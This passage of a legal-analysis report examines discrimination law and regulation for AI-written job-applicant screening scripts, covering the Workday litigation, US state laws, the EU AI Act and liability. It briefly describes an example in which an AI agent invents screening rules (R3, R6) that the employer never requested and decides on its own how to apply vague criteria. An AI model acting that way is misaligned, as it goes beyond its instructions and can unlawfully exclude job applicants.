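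Some alternative rules are illegal. Title VII forbids different cut-offs for different groups on employment tests, so allowing women a 24-month gap and men only 12 would be risky at best. Timing also matters because in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion exam after seeing the results by race. A company is safer if it compares rules on past applicants and chooses one before screening anyone with it.

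### Federal enforcement and private lawsuits

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact from AI. The agency can still sue over disparate treatment, so it could act against R6 or a filter like the one alleged in the iTutorGroup case.

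The order didn't change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still use it. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can sue even if the agency won't pursue the charge. The Mobley plaintiffs are relying on disparate impact in their request for class certification, as lawyers note in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

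Age claims by job applicants are less secure. In March 2026, Lin held that applicants can sue for disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that only employees can bring such claims. A claim about R3 could therefore succeed in California and fail in Illinois or Florida, at least under federal law.

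No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday says its software considers only job qualifications, not characteristics such as race or age, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. If this is true, it would help Workday defend against a disparate-treatment claim, but the software could still have an unequal effect through proxies for those characteristics.

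On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed class certification and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the available data didn't include it. It also says plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence, because people who join such a lawsuit have nearly all been rejected. Applicants' ages and a record of which scripts ran would be far more useful. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

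Plaintiffs may also be unable to see a company's own audit. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge in the case refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. The data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday didn't lose the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias. But a company that wants to use favourable results in its defence would probably have to disclose them.

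### Does a one-off script count as a regulated tool?

Title VII applies to a screening rule whether it is in a script or on a piece of paper. Newer laws add duties such as audits and notices, but only for tools that meet their definitions. These definitions differ on whether a short script written by an AI agent counts:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Is the example script covered? |
|---|---|---|
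| New York City Local Law 144 | enforced since July 2023 | unclear |
| Illinois HB 3773 | in force since 1 January 2026 | probably |
| California employment regulations | in force since 1 October 2025 | yes |
| California privacy regulations | apply from 1 January 2027 | only without real human involvement |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | yes, if it affects the decision |
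| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | apply from 2 December 2027 | unclear |

**New York City's Local Law 144** requires an independent bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses a covered tool. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require results by age, so an audit could miss R3.

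A covered tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The city's rules add that a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and their importance, in order to improve the accuracy of a prediction or classification. The agent chose the example script's inputs, which supports coverage. But nobody fitted the script to data, so it is doubtful that the agent chose the inputs to improve accuracy. If the law applies, an employer that gets a new script every month may need a new audit every month.

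Each breach carries a penalty of up to $1,500 per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to the New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit report doesn't prove a breach.

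**Illinois.** HB 3773 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring, and requires them to give notice when they use AI for these purposes. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and includes generative AI. The agent that wrote the script makes such inferences, although the finished script does not. An employer could argue that it used AI only for programming, but the better reading is probably that it used AI in recruitment, because the agent helped decide whom to reject.

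The law also forbids using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". On a broad reading, this covers R4 if the listed postcodes largely separate ethnic groups. On a narrow reading, the ban applies only if the employer uses the postcode to stand in for ethnicity, whereas R4 uses it to stand in for the ability to get to work. Even then, R4 could fall under the ban on discriminatory effects.

**California.** The state's employment regulations cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. They define an algorithm as a set of rules or instructions that a computer follows, so the script qualifies whether a person or an AI wrote it. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations don't require a bias test, but the quality, scope and recency of any testing, and the employer's response to the results, are relevant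 to a discrimination claim or defence.

Separate privacy regulations apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a tool only if it replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside the rules if a person understands its output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who simply emails everyone on the shortlist doesn't meet these conditions.

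Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone, whether or not it uses machine learning. The output must also be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome. The example shortlist meets both conditions. The act excludes tools used solely to organise information for human review. An employer might rely on this exclusion if a recruiter reads every application, but not if the recruiter sees only the applicants who pass the screening.

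From January, Colorado's SB 26-189 requires employers to tell applicants that they use such a tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, employers must describe the tool's role in plain language, and rejected applicants can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Employers must also keep records for three years, which may include version identifiers and change logs. A company that deletes the script after use will struggle to explain its decisions. The act doesn't require impact ratios or swap tests. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

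It is uncertain when enforcement of Colorado's new AI law will start. A federal court blocked enforcement of its predecessor in April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement of the new law as suspended too.

**European Union.** The AI Act classifies AI systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check data for bias and keep technical records. Employers that use them will have to arrange human oversight, monitor the system and inform the people affected. The act's introduction excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. The example script runs fixed rules, like ordinary software, but a person didn't define all of them. A regulator could treat the script as ordinary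 software, or treat the agent and its script together as one AI system. The act's high-risk requirements have been postponed to December 2027, but existing European laws against direct and indirect discrimination already apply to the script.

### Who is responsible for the script?

The employer is the clearest defendant because it used the script to reject people. It can't escape liability by handing its hiring decisions to someone else, and Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to Mills.

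Whether the agent's provider is also liable depends on what the employer delegated to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor can be liable as the employer's agent, in the legal sense, if its software performs a traditional hiring function such as rejecting applicants. The court said a spreadsheet vendor wouldn't be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

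The example falls between the two. The company asked for experience and a certificate, but the AI agent invented R3 and R6 and decided how to apply two vague criteria, which goes well beyond applying the employer's criteria by rote. However, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot hasn't agreed to screen anyone's applicants, and the company could have read the script before using it. The case for liability is stronger against a provider that sells its product as a recruiting agent.

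Under California law, a provider that counts as the employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, as Maatman and colleagues explain in their account of the June 2026 ruling. Lin also let claims by people outside California proceed because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Other providers based in the state could face similar claims.

Colorado's definition of a developer excludes a company that builds a tool for its own internal use, so the example employer would have only a deployer's duties. A chatbot's provider can also fall outside the act if nobody markets or intends the chatbot for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. However, the exclusion refers to intention "by a person", and one recruiter's plan to screen applicants could defeat it unless that phrase means only the people who supply the chatbot.

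Under the EU AI Act, a user who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A company that builds a permanent screening service on a chatbot could well fall under this rule. It is less clear that typing "shortlist these applicants" once changes the system's purpose.

The manager who typed the request is unlikely to be personally liable under the main federal employment laws, at least in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court there has ruled out claims against individual supervisors under Title VII and the age discrimination law. But if the request said "nobody too old", a court could treat it as evidence that the company intended to discriminate, so the company should save the request along with the script.
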